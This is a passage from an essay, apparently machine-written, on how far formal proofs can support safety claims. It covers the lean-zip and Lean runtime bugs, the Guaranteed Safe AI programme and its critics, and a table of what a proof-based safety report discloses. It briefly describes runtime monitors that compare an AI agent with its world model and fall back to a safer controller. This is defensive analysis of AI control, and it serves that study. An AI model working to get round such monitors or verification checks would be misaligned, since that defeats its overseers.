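The other flaw was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. But 64-bit integers wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it reserved only 23 bytes. The program could then write far more data into memory than it had reserved, which is the kind of error attackers look for.

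The theorem about compression would not have prevented either attack even if it had covered the whole program. It applies only to files that lean-zip's compressor produced, and an attacker makes files by hand. The theorem alone also doesn't guarantee any compression, because a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it.

More proofs could close some of these gaps. Someone could verify the archive reader, then the runtime, then a model of the processor. But James Fetzer argued in the 1980s that no proof can establish that such a model matches the physical machine, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) revives his argument. A proof relates formal objects to each other, and a physical machine is not a formal object. At some point, a person has to judge that the model fits the machine, preferably after measuring the machine.

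### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes basing the safety of advanced AI on arguments of this kind. An AI system would come with a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would produce a guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification. For the agent that runs the pump, the world model would be the Markov kernel, the specification "no failure within 200 steps", and the guarantee the limit of 0.2. By definition, the guarantee holds relative to the world model.

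Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, doubts that anyone can build good enough world models for the threats that matter most. Formal verification helped rule out software errors on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But by one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof about the software would not address the other 80%. Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A buyer who receives a machine with a proof of safety also still has to check that the proof describes that machine.

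The best reply is that a model can be useful for safety without being exact. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, explains that a world model can leave many things open as long as its claims are true. It might include only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. In the weather example, the operator could assume that a bad day follows a good one with probability at most 0.25, instead of exactly 0.2, and follows a bad one with probability at most 0.65, instead of exactly 0.6. If p is the chance of a bad day today, the chance of one tomorrow is at most 0.25 + 0.4p. Starting from a good day, the chance of a bad day never exceeds 0.42. This limit is weaker than the earlier one of one third, but it holds for every kernel within these ranges, even if the probabilities change from day to day.

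Ammann also rejects the idea that a guarantee has to rule out every failure, since a proved limit of 1% is a guarantee too. A monitor can also compare the running system with the model and switch to a simpler, safer controller when they disagree. This works best when there is some warning before a failure. In the example with the error states, a monitor would quickly detect that the agent was in an error state half the time, rather than the 1% estimated from the logs, but that might still be too late. After ten steps, the agent would have been in an error state five times and would already have failed with probability 41%.

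Another suggestion in the programme is to guarantee safety only for a short time and then verify the system again. The agent's limit for 50 steps is 0.05 instead of 0.2. But four periods of 50 steps bring the total back to 0.2, unless each new check uses what people have learned in the meantime to lower the risk per step.

A reader commenting on Dickson's essay makes a different objection, that some proposals are narrower than the ones Dickson attacks. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens does not require a simulation of the human body. This seems right, and it suggests that such guarantees are most plausible for a device's own behaviour, rather than for everything that could follow from it.

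Dickson's concern about world models has become more important as proofs have become easier to produce. The essay expected AI to help with theorem proving but to help little with modelling and measurement. AI provers have since improved enormously, and a theorem like the 200-step bound now takes almost no effort to prove. Finding out whether 0.001 is the right number for a real agent is about as hard as before. Ammann expects AI to speed up the modelling as well. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from ARIA, the British research agency that funds work in this area, aims to use AI to make both mathematical modelling and formal verification much faster. Its reason is that AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can verify it. Even some critics support this part of the agenda. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified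 software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

### Proofs that nobody reads

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, criticize machine-made proofs on different grounds. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof, and that formal verification of programs could not replace this. They now apply the argument to the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Their three objections concern mathematics, but each also applies to claims about safety.

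The first is that definitions can be wrong. Euler's formula is that the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. Euler didn't exclude solids shaped like a picture frame, for which the result is 0, and mathematicians argued for about a century before they settled on the right definition. Formal statements can fail in the same way. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) accepts that people decide together what to believe, but argues that they now discuss the statement instead of the proof, which is a good answer as long as somebody actually discusses it.

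The next objection is that trust in a proof rests on an endless chain of software. DeMillo and Lipton are right that checkers have had soundness bugs, but they overstate the problem. They say a reader has to trust the language model's reasoning, although a proof checker is meant to make that unnecessary. They also blame the false Collatz proof on blind spots that two checkers shared, but the two errors were unrelated. For most safety claims, an error in the checker is a much smaller worry than a wrong norm.

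Their last objection is that even a correct proof is useless if nobody can read it, because it conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". For safety, the strongest reply is that this bit can be very useful. An engineer who relies on an error bound needs it to be true but doesn't need to find it illuminating. People already rely on long calculations that no one reads, and DeMillo and Lipton themselves do not want to ban either those calculations or verified proofs.

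Still, the objection has some force here, because the proof of the 200-step bound, not its statement, showed that an average over visited states is enough. Someone with only a certificate would know that the original assumption was sufficient, but not which part of it mattered or how to weaken it. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) similarly argues that a certificate is a poor substitute for a person's own doubts. When a safety claim depends on a proof of millions of lines, it would help to have at least a short explanation of where the proof uses each assumption about the real system.

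### What to disclose

No one seems to have published a standard for reporting safety claims that rest on formal proofs. Fiedler and colleagues come closest when they demand that every assumption used for safety have a clear meaning for the people who apply the method and connect clearly to what they already know. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), a report on a large Lean project, is a useful model for the mathematical side because it has separate sections on exactly what the project formalized and on how to maintain trust as versions change.

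A safety report needs this information and more. The table lists the main items, with the entries the pump's operator might write for each of the two cases.

| What to disclose | Running the pump at speed 0.1 | Letting the agent run for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The claim in plain words | The motor will not overheat at this speed. | The agent will fail with probability at most 0.2. |
| What the theorem covers | Every function with norm at most 1 that matches the measurement | Every Markov kernel with a failure probability of at most 0.001 in each working state |
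| Where the key number comes from | A guess; the measurement shows only that the norm is at least 0.3. | An average over 1,000 logged states, which does not establish a limit for each state |
| When the claim stops following | If the norm is above about 3 | If the failure probability in some states is above about 0.0011 |
| What the proof leaves out | Errors in the temperature sensor, wear in the motor | Faults in the software under the agent, people who interfere with it |
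| What would withdraw the claim | New measurements whose interpolant has a norm above 1 | More frequent error states than in the logs |

Readers need the third row most, and it is also the row a report can most easily omit. It shows that neither claim is ready to use. The fourth row shows the margin for error, which is almost zero for the agent. The pump is safe even if the true norm is 2, so the operator needs only good evidence that the norm is below 3, not its exact value.

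The report should also include the formal statement with its definitions, the axioms, the software versions and each checker's results, so that others can repeat the check. It should name the person who judged that the model fits the machine, and give the date. A new motor, a new version of the agent or a different site can make an assumption false even though the proof is unchanged, so each should prompt a review of the assumptions.
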